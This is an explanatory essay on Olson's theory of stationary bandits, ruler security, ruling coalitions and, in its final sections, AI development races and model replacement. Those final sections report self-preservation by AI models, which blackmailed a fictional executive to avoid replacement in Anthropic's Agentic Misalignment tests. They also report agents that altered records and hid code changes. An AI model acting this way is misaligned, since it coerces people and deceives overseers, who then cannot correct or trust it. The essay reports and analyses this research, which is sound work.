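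Olson could fairly reply that Mobutu was not secure in the way that McGuire and Olson's autocrat is, because Mobutu was safe only while his country stayed poor. If roads made no difference to a ruler's chance of falling, the last term in Robinson's formula would be zero and a larger stake in the economy would make the ruler build more. But this reply limits the theory to rulers who would keep power however rich, educated and well connected their subjects became, and there may have been few of those.

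### The half-secure ruler

A ruler may block development because it would help rivals take power. Robinson and the economist Daron Acemoglu called this the *replacement effect*. Their paper *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2000) gives several reasons why new technology might weaken a ruler. It may enrich a rival group, as industry enriched factory owners. It may also cause unrest in unexpected places. A ruler with twelve battalions who knows that only three regions are dangerous can send four to each. If industry could cause unrest in any of twelve regions, he has only one battalion for each.

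In their model, a ruler either adopts an innovation or blocks it, and the citizens then decide whether to replace him. They are more likely to keep a ruler who makes them richer, but the innovation also makes him easier to remove. The table applies their formulas to an innovation that raises output by a tenth and cuts the ruler's advantage over his rivals by two thirds. If he survives, his position is worth 110 coins with the innovation and 100 without it.

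| The ruler's position | Chance of surviving if he adopts | Chance of surviving if he blocks | Adopting is worth | Blocking is worth | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage over rivals | 50% | 40% | 55 | 40 | Adopts |
| Small advantage | 60% | 70% | 66 | 70 | Blocks |
| Safe only if nothing changes | 70% | 100% | 77 | 100 | Blocks |
| Almost safe | 90% | 100% | 99 | 100 | Blocks |
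| Safe whatever happens | 100% | 100% | 110 | 100 | Adopts |

A ruler with no advantage adopts the innovation because the citizens will probably throw him out if he doesn't. A ruler who is safe whatever happens adopts it because he will still be there to tax the extra output. Rulers whose security falls between these extremes block it. A ruler who is perfectly safe as long as nothing changes will accept an innovation that raises output by 10 per cent only if he has at least a 91 per cent chance of staying in power afterwards.

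The last row supports Olson, since full security makes a selfish ruler welcome growth. The rows above it show that as a ruler moves from fierce competition to full security, he first becomes less willing to accept change and only later more willing. *Consolidation* is the point at which an agent or coalition no longer faces a rival able to displace it. A ruler who has defeated all his present rivals has not reached it if growth would create new ones. Partial consolidation may be the worst stage for his subjects, because he is strong enough to stop development and still has a reason to.

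Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret the spread of industry in the nineteenth century. They argue that American politicians faced too much competition to block it, while the landed aristocracies of Britain and later Germany felt safe enough to allow it. In their account, the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary controlled their countries but blocked industry because they feared revolution. By 1850, Russia had 501 kilometres of railway and Britain had 9,797. Russia did industrialise after losing the Crimean War in 1856, and in 1905 it had the kind of revolution its rulers had feared.

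The British case fits this explanation less well than it seems to. Reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884 gave the vote to more people outside the landed class, so the aristocracy was not guaranteed to keep its power. It may have accepted industry because it expected to lose power slowly and keep its land and wealth, which a Russian noble could not count on. There is also no independent measure of how secure each aristocracy felt, so it is easy to call one secure just because it did not resist industry.

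A foreign threat can lead a ruler to adopt an innovation he would otherwise block. The ruler with a small advantage blocks it because 70 coins is more than 66. But when a foreign power has a 50 per cent chance of conquering his country if it stays backward, and a 45 per cent chance if it modernises, blocking is worth 35 coins and adopting about 36, so he adopts. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Russia changed course after its defeat and why Japan industrialised under pressure from Western powers. A ruler who had eliminated every foreign rival would lose this reason to modernise, and would govern better only if he also had nothing to fear at home.

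### The price of becoming secure

The steps that make a ruler more secure, and so lengthen his horizon, may also weaken his government. Suppose a ruler nets 25 coins a year, has a discount rate of 3 per cent and faces a 10 per cent annual risk of losing power. His position is worth 192 coins. He could cut the risk to 2 per cent by breaking up the group of nobles who run his tax offices and might also overthrow him. Even if that reduced his net revenue to 16 coins a year, the value of his position would rise to 320 coins.

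In *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* (2022), Yuhua Wang, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that China's emperors faced a "sovereign's dilemma": an elite united enough to strengthen the state is also united enough to depose its ruler. Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), several hundred noble clans married among themselves and shared power with the emperor. Coups toppled five of the last twelve Tang emperors. A rebellion in the late ninth century destroyed the clans. The emperors of the Song dynasty, founded in 960, recruited officials by examination from scattered local families who had few ties to one another.

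Chinese emperors became much safer, and by the eighteenth century the average reign lasted almost 20 years. But taxes fell from over 15 per cent of the economy in the early Song period to almost 1 per cent under the Qing, the last dynasty. The Song emperor Shenzong, who came to the throne in 1067, promoted reformers to strengthen the treasury and the army against nomads from the north. A minister advised him to keep people of different opinions at court, "stirring each other up", so that none would dare to do wrong. Shenzong kept the reformers' opponents in office, and they undermined the reform. Some forty years after his death, the Song lost northern China to invaders.

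Wang's evidence shows that the state grew weaker, not that its subjects grew poorer. A government that takes 1 per cent of income leaves people nearly all they produce, although it can do little for them, and local families may take what the emperor does not. Eighteenth-century China had a growing population and long periods of internal peace. Song emperors were already safer than their predecessors while the state still taxed heavily, so the later decline may have had other causes, such as the difficulty of running a much larger empire. The Tang comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the court had lost control of several provinces before coups became so common.

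The dilemma is still a serious problem for Olson, whose secure autocrat would never settle for 1 per cent if he could collect more. A ruler who faces it can also lengthen his own time horizon by shortening other people's. Robinson cites an account of Cameroon in which Ahidjo moved senior officials between posts so quickly that none could build a following. Like the Mughal emperors' officers, these officials had little reason to look ahead, however long Ahidjo expected to rule.

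### Rulers who want something else

Olson's secure ruler governs fairly well because he wants revenue, and prosperous subjects provide more of it. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?*, the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that the worst stationary bandits wanted revenue above all. Stalin and Mao may have wanted as much personal power as possible, or something odder. Cowen adds that a stationary bandit has more to lose than a roving one, so he may resist freedom harder because he fears that richer and freer subjects would overthrow him.

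Olson could reply that a ruler who wants a large army or a network of informers needs taxes to pay for them, so he has a reason to keep his subjects productive whatever his ultimate goal. In the economist Ronald Wintrobe's model, as The Independent Review (1999) describes it, dictators care about some mixture of power and personal consumption. Wintrobe calls a dictator who cares only about consumption a "tinpot" and one who cares only about power "totalitarian".

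Olson's reply works for a ruler who wants things that money can buy, but a ruler who wants obedience for its own sake, or wants to remake society, may accept lower output to achieve that. A love of power also strengthens Robinson's argument. Suppose that the patient ruler with the 500-coin position enjoys office so much that he would pay 25 coins a year for the pleasure. His position is now worth 1,000 coins to him, so a road that adds 2 percentage points to his chance of falling carries an expected loss of about 20 coins instead of 10, while the road is no more useful to him than before.

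Cowen's objection is hard to test, since one can always explain a ruler's behaviour by attributing a suitable motive to him. It also doesn't imply that secure rulers will govern badly, because some may want to be loved, or to be remembered for ending poverty. Security lets a ruler follow his own wishes, and Olson's theory covers only rulers whose wishes require other people to be productive.

### What nobody tells the ruler

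The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so he cannot know who supports him. Wintrobe called this the "dictator's dilemma" and concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid. In December 1989, four days before his death, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd in the centre of Bucharest, where tens of thousands had cheered him in 1968. This time people jeered, and video of the speech shows his shock.

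Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, found in a model that this conclusion holds only in some cases. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a ruler is popular, and that crowds always cheer a popular ruler. In a mild regime, crowds might cheer an unpopular ruler one time in ten, so cheering raises the chance that he is popular to 87 per cent. In a harsh regime, they might cheer an unpopular ruler nine times in ten, so cheering raises the chance only to 43 per cent and he learns almost nothing from it.

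The ruler's opponents hear the same cheers and draw the same conclusions. In a mild regime they believe the cheering and stay at home, so he is safe without acting. In a very harsh one he ignores the cheering and calls out the security forces every time, which adds little expense because he already pays them. He is in danger between these extremes, where he may act as if the cheers are real while his opponents act as if they are not. Gehlbach and colleagues think Ceauşescu misjudged his support in this way. Elections that a ruler partly controls can help him here, because a win discourages his opponents even when they suspect some fraud.

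Repression can leave a ruler badly mistaken about how secure he is, even when it does not make him less secure. This matters because Olson's argument depends on what a ruler expects. A ruler who wrongly thinks he is about to fall has a reason to plunder, while one who wrongly thinks he is safe may keep investing until he is overthrown.

Gehlbach and colleagues model only the threat of overthrow, but fear can also distort economic reports, leaving even a far-sighted ruler unaware of what his orders are doing. During Mao's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Mao had nothing to gain from the famine in revenue or in power, so bad information may have caused it as much as unusual aims did.

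### When a king is worse than bandits

Moselle and Polak (2001) dispute Olson's assumption that almost any stationary bandit is better for his subjects than roving ones. Their paper, *A Model of a Predatory State*, shows that a state whose rulers tax for their own benefit can leave people with lower output and welfare than organised banditry or even anarchy. An earlier version extended this conclusion to a long-lived king whose taxes people have learned to expect, so the result does not depend on the ruler having a short horizon.

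The running example can show how this is possible, though their own model is different. Real bandits are less thorough than McGuire and Olson's, who take everything. Suppose they reach a village one year in four and take that year's whole harvest, which discourages work about as much as a 25 per cent tax. Suppose also that the village could produce 150 coins' worth without a king's roads and courts, and 200 with them. Under the bandits it produces about 112 coins' worth and keeps 84. Under a secure king who taxes at 50 per cent, it produces 100 and keeps 50. The king's roads and courts are useful, but the village is worse off under him because he takes twice the share that the bandits take on average.

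Moselle and Polak also find that public goods can make people worse off once taxes adjust. A remote village might produce 60 coins' worth of goods and pay only a tenth in tax because the collector seldom gets there, leaving it with 54. A new road raises production to 100, but it also lets the collector come every month and take half, so the village keeps 50. The king will build the road because his revenue rises from 6 to 50, even though it leaves the villagers worse off. A selfish ruler chooses public goods for the revenue they bring, and some of the most profitable may be those that make people easier to tax.

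Moselle and Polak find that a weak state in transition from banditry can also lower output and welfare, and that a corrupt one that makes deals with bandits is especially bad. *Anarchy and Development*, a paper from the Mercatus Center in the United States, treats good government as unavailable to the poorest countries and argues that many predatory governments do more harm than having no government.

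Evidence from eastern Congo gives this argument limited support. Households in Basile lost less to taxes and theft combined after the FDLR rebels had to leave, so in economic terms the stationary bandits had been worse than the raids. But kidnapping and rape increased greatly, and a comparison of economic losses alone leaves out protection from violence.

### Can some insecurity help?

If full security has these drawbacks, a ruler who might lose power could sometimes govern better. Campante, Chor and Do (2008), in *Instability and the Incentives for Corruption*, distinguish two ways a ruler can enrich himself: embezzling public money and taking bribes from firms in exchange for licences. A ruler who may soon fall embezzles heavily, as Olson would expect, but he sells few licences because no firm will pay much for a mining concession that the next government may cancel. As he becomes safer,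 he embezzles less but firms will pay more for his licences, so corruption falls at first and then rises.

In surveys of perceived corruption from 2002 to 2005, countries scored best where chief executives had stayed in office for about seven to nine years on average, and worse where the average was much shorter or much longer. In Mexico, where the PRI held power for more than seventy years, companies with large government contracts routinely included the official's commission in their costs. Embezzlement also flourished in Brazil under President Fernando Collor, whose hold on power was weak, until Congress impeached him in 1992. His party held only 6.3 per cent of the seats in Congress, and few of his appointees could expect to stay long.

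The survey results mix democracies with autocracies, so a country in the middle may owe its low corruption to elections and courts. A study of Brazilian mayors that Campante and colleagues cite gives cleaner evidence for one half of their argument. Mayors in their second term, which by law had to be their last, were more corrupt than mayors in their first. Because the term limit fixed the mayors' time horizon in advance, researchers didn't have to infer it from their behaviour. However, mayors in their first term also wanted to win re-election, a motive that an autocrat may not have.

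Olson might not object much to the bribes in stable countries, because a firm pays for a ten-year licence only if it trusts the ruler to honour it, and a steady commission resembles a tax. But the money goes to the ruler, the licence often shuts out competitors, and in the model each licence uses up resources that would otherwise have helped the economy grow.

This result and Acemoglu and Robinson's measure different things, so both can be true even though this one finds intermediate security best and theirs finds it worst. A half-secure ruler may take fewer bribes than a fully secure one and still block railway construction.

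Polishchuk and Syunyaev also see some benefit in insecure power, because rulers who own property and expect to leave office have a reason to strengthen property rights. They tested this on 110 countries between 2000 and 2009. Among the less democratic countries whose rulers were probably wealthy, they found that property was safer where leadership changed more often.

The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody has good records of what rulers own. Polishchuk and Syunyaev used two substitutes. They used the country's general inequality, assuming that rulers are among the rich, and the chief executive's years in office, assuming that he had used them to enrich himself. Clague and colleagues had taken years in office as a sign that a ruler felt safe. If property is more secure under a man who has ruled for fifteen years, the reason may be that he expects to stay for another fifteen, or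 that he has collected enough estates to worry about what happens when he leaves.

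## Can a ruling coalition be patient?

Olson's far-sighted ruler was one man who controlled a whole territory. In many governments a group holds power, such as party leaders, a military junta, or a king and his nobles. Such a group can outlast any of its members, and the economies of autocracies in which a party or an army limits the leader have grown about as fast as those of democracies. But the members can still ruin their subjects if each takes from them separately, and they may have more to fear from one another than from outsiders.

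### Four tolls on one river

Suppose the number of boats travelling down a river each year is 100 minus the total toll in coins. A single owner of the river charges 50 coins, so fifty boats come and he collects 2,500 coins. He would collect 2,400 if he charged 40 or 60.

Now suppose that four lords each own a stretch of the river and set their tolls independently. Each charges 20 coins, because when the other three do so, the fourth collects 400 by matching them and only 375 by charging 15 or 25. The total toll rises to 80, traffic falls from 50 boats to 20, and the lords together collect 1,600, which is less than a single owner would collect.

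A lord who raises his toll keeps all the extra money from the boats that still come, while the other three bear most of the loss from the boats that stay at home. The lords would set the same tolls each year even if they were certain to keep their stretches forever, so short horizons are not the cause. The problem gets worse as the number of lords grows. Ten lords would charge a combined toll of about 91 coins and collect only 826.

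In *Corruption* (1993), Shleifer and Vishny applied this reasoning to officials who take bribes. They argued that corruption is very high under weak governments that do not control their own agencies. If a trader needs permits from several offices, each office can set its own bribe without considering how much business it drives away from the others.

Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, tested the idea on the roads of Aceh, an Indonesian province where a thirty-year civil war ended in 2005. Surveyors rode with truck drivers on 304 trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff. After the peace agreement, the government withdrew over 30,000 police and soldiers from Aceh, and on one route the number of checkpoints in the province fell from about 30 to between 2 and 3. The route continued into North Sumatra, where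 the number of checkpoints hardly changed but officers began to charge more. A 10 per cent fall in checkpoints along the whole route raised the average payment in North Sumatra by roughly 5 to 8 per cent.

The toll example predicts this response. If two of the four lords disappeared, the other two would raise their tolls from 20 coins to about 33, and the total toll would fall from 80 to 67. A single commander setting every payment would have raised the remaining ones enough to make up the whole loss, and some of the estimates are consistent with that. The bribes were also modest, at 13 per cent of the cost of a trip. Olken and Barron mention fear of a crackdown as one reason officers might limit their demands. About two weeks after Olken and Barron published their early results, the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell by more than a quarter.

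If the four lords agreed to charge 12.5 coins each, each would collect 625 coins a year instead of 400. One who broke the agreement by charging about 31 would collect 977 that year, but if the others then went back to charging 20, he would collect 400 in every later year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, he does better by keeping the agreement as long as his chance of losing his stretch in any year is below about 37 per cent. The limit is about 23 per cent among ten lords and below 1 per cent among a hundred.

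So a coalition can be patient, but the more members it has, the more secure each of them needs to be. The agreement also works only if the lords can see one another's tolls, because a lord who can secretly take a payment from each boat risks little by cheating.

### Most dictators fall to insiders

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), studied authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders removed 205, slightly more than two thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

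These figures leave out leaders who died naturally in office or left through an election, a party vote or a hereditary succession. We can therefore use them to see who removes dictators, but not how often dictators fall. They may also understate the public's role, because officers sometimes turn on a leader only after mass protests have begun.

Svolik argues that a dictator and his allies cannot rely on any agreement to share power, because no independent authority exists to enforce it. The allies can defend their share only by threatening to overthrow him, which is a poor defence against small losses. Suppose an ally's position is worth 100 coins, and a rebellion has a 70 per cent chance of restoring it and would otherwise leave him with nothing. Rebelling is then worth 70 coins to him. The ally will rebel if the dictator takes away his regiment and cuts the value of his position to 60,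 but not if the dictator only replaces a few of his officers and cuts it to 95. Losing those officers makes a later rebellion less likely to succeed, however, so the dictator can safely take more next time.

A dictator who gets away with this often enough becomes what Svolik calls an *established* autocrat, one whose allies can no longer threaten him, like Stalin after the purges or Mao after 1958. Few dictators reach this position, but those who do rarely fall to their inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising toppled Muammar Gaddafi.

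A ruler can gain the security that Olson's theory requires by destroying the coalition that brought him to power. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) argues that leaders tend to concentrate power when the main threat comes from insiders and to liberalise when it comes from the public. If so, a coalition whose members distrust one another is likely to shrink.

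Svolik thinks that councils and politburos can help, because regular meetings and fixed rules let a dictator's allies notice if he tries to take their power, and make them less likely to rebel over a misunderstanding. He gave China's leadership since the 1990s as an example. However, China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader in 2022. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which gives them the means to challenge him. A politburo whose members command no troops and control no budgets may see what the leader is doing but be unable to stop him.

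### Why a ruler might want to be removable

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, the economist Roger Myerson (2008) asks why anyone would fight for a leader who could refuse to reward his supporters once he had won. In his main example, an island brings its ruler 90 coins a year, and a challenger arrives every five years on average. The ruler needs captains to fight for him, and each battle costs a captain the equivalent of 5 coins. If both sides have 30 captains, each side has an even chance of winning, and a captain won't fight for less than 2.5 coins a year.

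Paying 30 captains leaves the ruler 15 coins a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, and allowing for the battles he may lose, his position is worth 100 coins. If he cheated his captains and kept all 90 coins a year until the next challenger beat him, the position would be worth 360. When the captains can punish him only by refusing to fight in the next battle, he gains by cheating them. They can foresee this, so they never join him.

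A leader can recruit supporters if they meet regularly, hear one another's complaints and can depose him as soon as he cheats any of them, because he then gains nothing by cheating. Myerson calls this a strong court, and concludes that a leader whose supporters can remove him has an advantage over one who answers to nobody.

The court in Myerson's model removes a ruler only if he breaks his promises. The threat of removal can therefore restrain him without shortening his horizon, unlike the insecurity that makes Olson's ruler plunder.

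The court protects only its own members, though, who receive 75 of the 90 coins in the example. The ruler can still cheat anyone the captains regard as an outsider, so a coalition may keep every promise to its members while plundering everyone else.

Stalin is an obvious problem for Myerson's theory because he killed many of his own supporters. Myerson treats him as an exception, possible only because his early supporters failed to foresee what he would do. But the theory assumes that supporters foresee everything, and Svolik's account of gradual losses explains the case better. Myerson also assumes that every regime will eventually face a challenger whom only willing supporters can defeat. The less often challengers come, the less a ruler has to fear from supporters who can only desert him. Once his rule is consolidated, only the court's power to depose him would make him keep his promises.

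### How many people will the coalition admit?

Myerson also considers captains who rule without a leader and share the revenue equally. Each new member reduces everyone else's share, so they keep the group small even though this makes it weaker. In the example, such groups settle at 18 members, compared with 30 captains under a single leader. If challengers came less often than once in twenty years, the members would always want their group to be smaller than its rivals.

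A larger coalition might treat its subjects better. Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, models an elite that can either seize other people's wealth and divide it, or spend it on a public good. Suppose each coin spent on the public good is worth a tenth of a coin to each person. An elite of five would rather seize the coin and divide it, because each member gets a fifth, but an elite of twenty prefers the public good, because each member's share of the coin would be only a twentieth. People outside the larger elite then have a reason to invest, because the elite will no longer take what they produce.

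A small elite may therefore gain by admitting new members, because admitting them changes what the elite will later want. It would stop at ten members, the smallest number that prefers the public good, and would never extend property rights to everyone. Langtry suggests that China's economic reforms after 1978 fit this pattern, since the Communist Party gave more people secure property without giving them a vote. But the model assumes that the elite cannot take back rights it has granted, and a dictator's allies usually lack that assurance.

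### When nobody can win

Olson thought that whoever overthrows an autocrat will normally become the next autocrat, because the position is so profitable. Democracy emerges by accident, when several groups are so evenly matched that none can overpower the rest. Their leaders can keep fighting without result or agree to share power. An independent court protects each group from the others. They can also accept elections, because no group knows who will win, and the rest can form an alliance against any group that threatens to win every time.

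The leaders in such a system may have very short horizons, but judges and rival politicians stop them from plundering, so the long horizon comes from the legal system rather than from any leader. Myerson adds that a leader's own side might help to enforce the law, because if he breaks a constitution he has sworn to obey, his supporters may conclude that he will break his promises to them too.

Olson's main example is England in 1689. The civil wars had produced no lasting winner, and after Oliver Cromwell's death no religious or economic faction could defeat all the others. The restored Stuart kings might have done so, but they made so many mistakes that their usual opponents united against them. None of the victors could rule alone, and none wanted to give the new monarchs, William and Mary, the power to do so. They settled for a Parliament in which they all had a place, and protected themselves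 from one another with independent judges and a Bill of Rights.

Olson added a further condition that the rival groups must either live "scrambled together", so that no leader can retreat to one region and rule it as a small autocracy, or live in regions too small to survive alone. Otherwise a stalemate can produce several small autocracies instead of a parliament, as it did in warlord China, where no warlord could conquer all the others but each had his own army and many had their own territory.

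Olson gives no evidence that England's rivals were mixed in this way, but they largely were. The armies of the 1640s held different regions, but both sides had supporters in nearly every county. By 1689, Anglicans and Protestant dissenters lived in the same towns. The American colonies, his other example, fit less well because each already had its own territory. He replies that many of them were also internally divided and were used to governing themselves.

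Other facts about 1689 weaken Olson's account of a bargain among equals. William had arrived with a Dutch army, and he accepted limits on his power partly because he needed Parliament's money for his war with France. The settlement also excluded Catholics, who could not sit in Parliament until 1829. In Ireland, William's victory allowed the Protestant minority to dominate the Catholic majority. Protestants barred Catholics from office and restricted their right to own land. The Irish case fits Olson's theory, since a group that could overpower its rivals did not share power with them.

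### Can stability last too long?

Olson had earlier argued, in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), that long stability slows a country's growth because it lets narrow interest groups accumulate. Trade associations and unions form slowly, because each member would rather leave the work to others, but they seldom dissolve. After a long peace, a country has many such groups pressing for tariffs, subsidies and rules that keep out competitors. War and revolution destroy these groups. Olson used this to explain why West Germany and Japan grew faster than Britain after 1945, although they also had more to rebuild.

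Rose-Ackerman (2003), in *Was Mancur a Maoist?*, sees an inconsistency in Olson's work. In his 1982 book, Olson argued that instability makes democracies more accountable because it upsets entrenched interests, but after the fall of communism in Europe he argued that one stable autocrat was better than many competing bandits.

The two views are partly compatible, because security makes a group look further ahead without giving it a larger stake in the country. A lobby whose members earn 1 per cent of national income bears almost none of the damage it does, however long it expects to last. Such lobbies are like the lords who charged tolls on the river, and a few more lobbies form every decade.

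But this does not explain how a country could get rid of its lobbies. An upheaval violent enough to destroy them would also frighten people out of investing, and the courts that protect a mill from the government also protect a lobby's right to organise. Autocracy may not solve the problem either, since Murrell and Olson blamed the decline of the planned economies on officials who gradually learned to collude.

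In Grier and Munger's figures, growth outside autocracies keeps rising slowly as regimes age, which gives little support to the idea that stable democracies inevitably stagnate.

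## Would short-termism among competing AIs end once one side won?

Companies and states competing to build the most capable AI resemble Olson's insecure ruler. Each may lose its position to a rival within a few years, so each has a reason to take quick gains and leave the later damage to others. If rivalry is the only cause of this short-termism, it should end when one side wins, much as raiding ends when one bandit drives off the rest.

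### From rivalry to patience

The first of the argument's four steps is the claim that rivalry makes every competitor's position insecure. The economist Robin Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, describes an extreme case, in which humanity's descendants are spreading between the stars a million years from now and no government can control those at the front. Colonists who stop to look after a star system fall behind. Like roving bandits, the leaders use up each system as fast as they can to launch the next ships, "neglecting long-term consequences" for the place they leave. Hanson thought there was at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants, so the case is more an illustration than a forecast.

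The risk of losing its position adds to a competitor's discount rate, as it does to a ruler's. Suppose a developer can gain $10 million by skipping a safety test, but the resulting flaw will cost it $2 million in every later year that it keeps its position. At a discount rate of 3 per cent and with no rivals, the flaw costs about $67 million in today's money, so the developer runs the test. If it has a 30 per cent chance each year of losing its position, the flaw costs it only about $6 million, so it skips the test.

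Once one side has consolidated power, it no longer has rivals. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy from inside or outside. It might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that only a singleton can keep sacrificing productivity for other things it values. A country that did so among rivals would lose ground to countries that cared only about output, and might have to give up its policy or disappear.

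A human ruler with no rivals still grows old, but an AI need not age and could make exact copies of itself. Bostrom points out that a mind running on a computer could check each copy against the original before switching it on. An AI that had no rivals and did not age could therefore expect to collect the rewards of waiting.

Olson wrote about human rulers who tax farmers, so applying his theory to competing AIs extends it. Bostrom's argument is more about coordination and evolution than about anyone's discount rate. The comparison also leaves out the important fact that a competitor in a race can lose by waiting.

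Suppose a developer thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it launches a system now and a 40 per cent chance if it spends a year testing first. The tests would prevent an accident costing $50 million soon after launch. An impatient developer might value winning at $100 million. The delay would cost it $20 million in expected value, less than the accident would, so it runs the tests. A patient developer might value winning at $1 billion because it gives more weight to later years. The delay would cost it $200 million, so it launches now. Robinson's patient ruler refuses to build roads for a similar reason.

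So a developer in a hurry may have a very long horizon. If the accident did lasting damage, a patient developer would also give more weight to that damage, and might still choose to wait. A long horizon doesn't weaken the claim that victory would end the rush, since a winner has no race to lose. In formal models of AI races, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that rivals push a dangerous technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and may never stop if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped.

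### Who would have won?

A company, a state, a coalition and an AI system would each be secure against different people after winning.

| Winner | Who could displace it during the race | Who might still displace it or its leaders afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Other developers | Its government, shareholders or staff |
| A state | Other states | Rivals for power at home |
| A coalition | Outsiders and members who defect | Its own members |
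| An AI system | Other AIs and its own developer | Its developer, if it still controls the system |

A company that beats every other AI developer has won the market, but its government can still tax it, break it up or take it over. It is not a singleton unless it has become stronger than the state. Fear of the government could keep the company focused on the short term, but might also stop it from abusing its position.

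If a state won, its leaders could still lose power in a coup or an election. Insiders oust most of the dictators who lose power unconstitutionally, and defeating a foreign rival would not end that threat. Victory could even make insiders bolder, because a coup would no longer risk inviting an invasion.

A coalition has to hold together. Bostrom speculates that advanced agents might use mind-scanning and control over their own motives to commit themselves permanently to an alliance. If they could, they would not need to watch one another as a dictator and his allies do. Humans can't commit themselves this way, and a treaty between states that use AI still depends on the humans who signed it.

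The winning side can include agents with different time horizons, though people often talk about "the winner" as if it were a single agent with a single horizon. The chief executive of a company expected to last fifty years might expect to leave in five, and the AI doing most of the company's work might be replaced by a newer version within months.

### A model that expects replacement

The prospect of replacement by a newer model makes an AI model's tenure insecure. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being replaced each month has only about an 8 per cent chance of lasting two years. If it had goals of its own that extended beyond those two years, it would be in the position of a ruler who expects to fall. It is uncertain whether today's models have such goals.

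An AI might remain short-sighted even if its developer won, because a company with no competitors could replace its models as often as before, though it might be under less pressure to. A king with a trusted heir can look beyond his own death. Similarly, a model that cared only about its goals would be secure if each successor shared them.

*Agentic Misalignment* describes how 16 leading models from several developers behaved when the AI company Anthropic threatened them with replacement in 2025. Each model played Alex, an AI that read a fictional company's emails and could send its own without approval. In the main test, Anthropic told the model to serve American interests. The emails showed that the fictional company was adopting a more global outlook and would replace Alex later that day with a model that shared it. They also revealed that Kyle, the executive in charge, was having an affair.

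Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail Kyle 96 per cent of the time. The rate was 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, 15 per cent for GPT-4o and 9 per cent for Qwen3-235B. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with this prompt, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12 per cent.

In other versions, Anthropic separated the threat of replacement from the conflict over goals. Some models misbehaved even when the replacement had the same priorities and performed better. The idea of an heir doesn't explain this, because a model acting only to further its goals should have supported the replacement. Conflict over goals alone also produced misbehaviour, even when the emails made clear that nobody would replace the model. Anthropic found no misbehaviour when there was neither a threat nor a conflict.

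Anthropic had designed the story so that blackmail looked like the only way out. Other employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and nobody could reach the chief executive or the rest of the board in time. Models generally preferred an ethical option when they had one, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes Wyatt Walls, who pointed to a test suggesting that the self-preservation depended on one line in the model's instructions. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point of the exercise was to have results vivid enough to make the risk real to policymakers. These are good reasons not to treat 96 per cent as an estimate of how often a model would resort to blackmail at work.

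The experiment is also an imperfect test of Olson's theory. His insecure ruler takes what he can before he loses power, whereas these models were trying to keep their position. They were more like a ruler who confiscates property to pay his soldiers. A closer test would give a model no way to prevent its replacement, vary the date from that afternoon to next year, and see whether the model was more willing to cause lasting damage for a quick gain when the date was closer. Anthropic compared imminent replacement with none at all, so its results are weak evidence of what a longer tenure would do.

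### The blackmail stopped, but the replacements did not

Later training changed the behaviour a great deal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the behaviour came mainly from a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted mostly of chat and had hardly covered tool use. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. In a related test involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

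Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the AI in the examples also reasoned well about its ethics. A far smaller set of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice worked at least as well. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave) and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

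No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test, according to an Anthropic summary that skybrian quotes in *Teaching Claude why*. The models' tenure did not become more secure in this period, because Anthropic kept releasing new ones. Insecure tenure therefore does not inevitably lead to blackmail, which seems to have come largely from what the models had learned about how an AI in that situation acts.

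A perfect score on a well-known test is weaker evidence than it seems. Models trained after Anthropic published the scenario may have had descriptions of it in their training data, and in the original experiments Claude misbehaved less when its output expressed the belief that it was in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on imitations of the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. Anthropic has since described other failures in simulated work, including agents that altered records and hid a change to a program's code.

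### Paying a model that has little to lose

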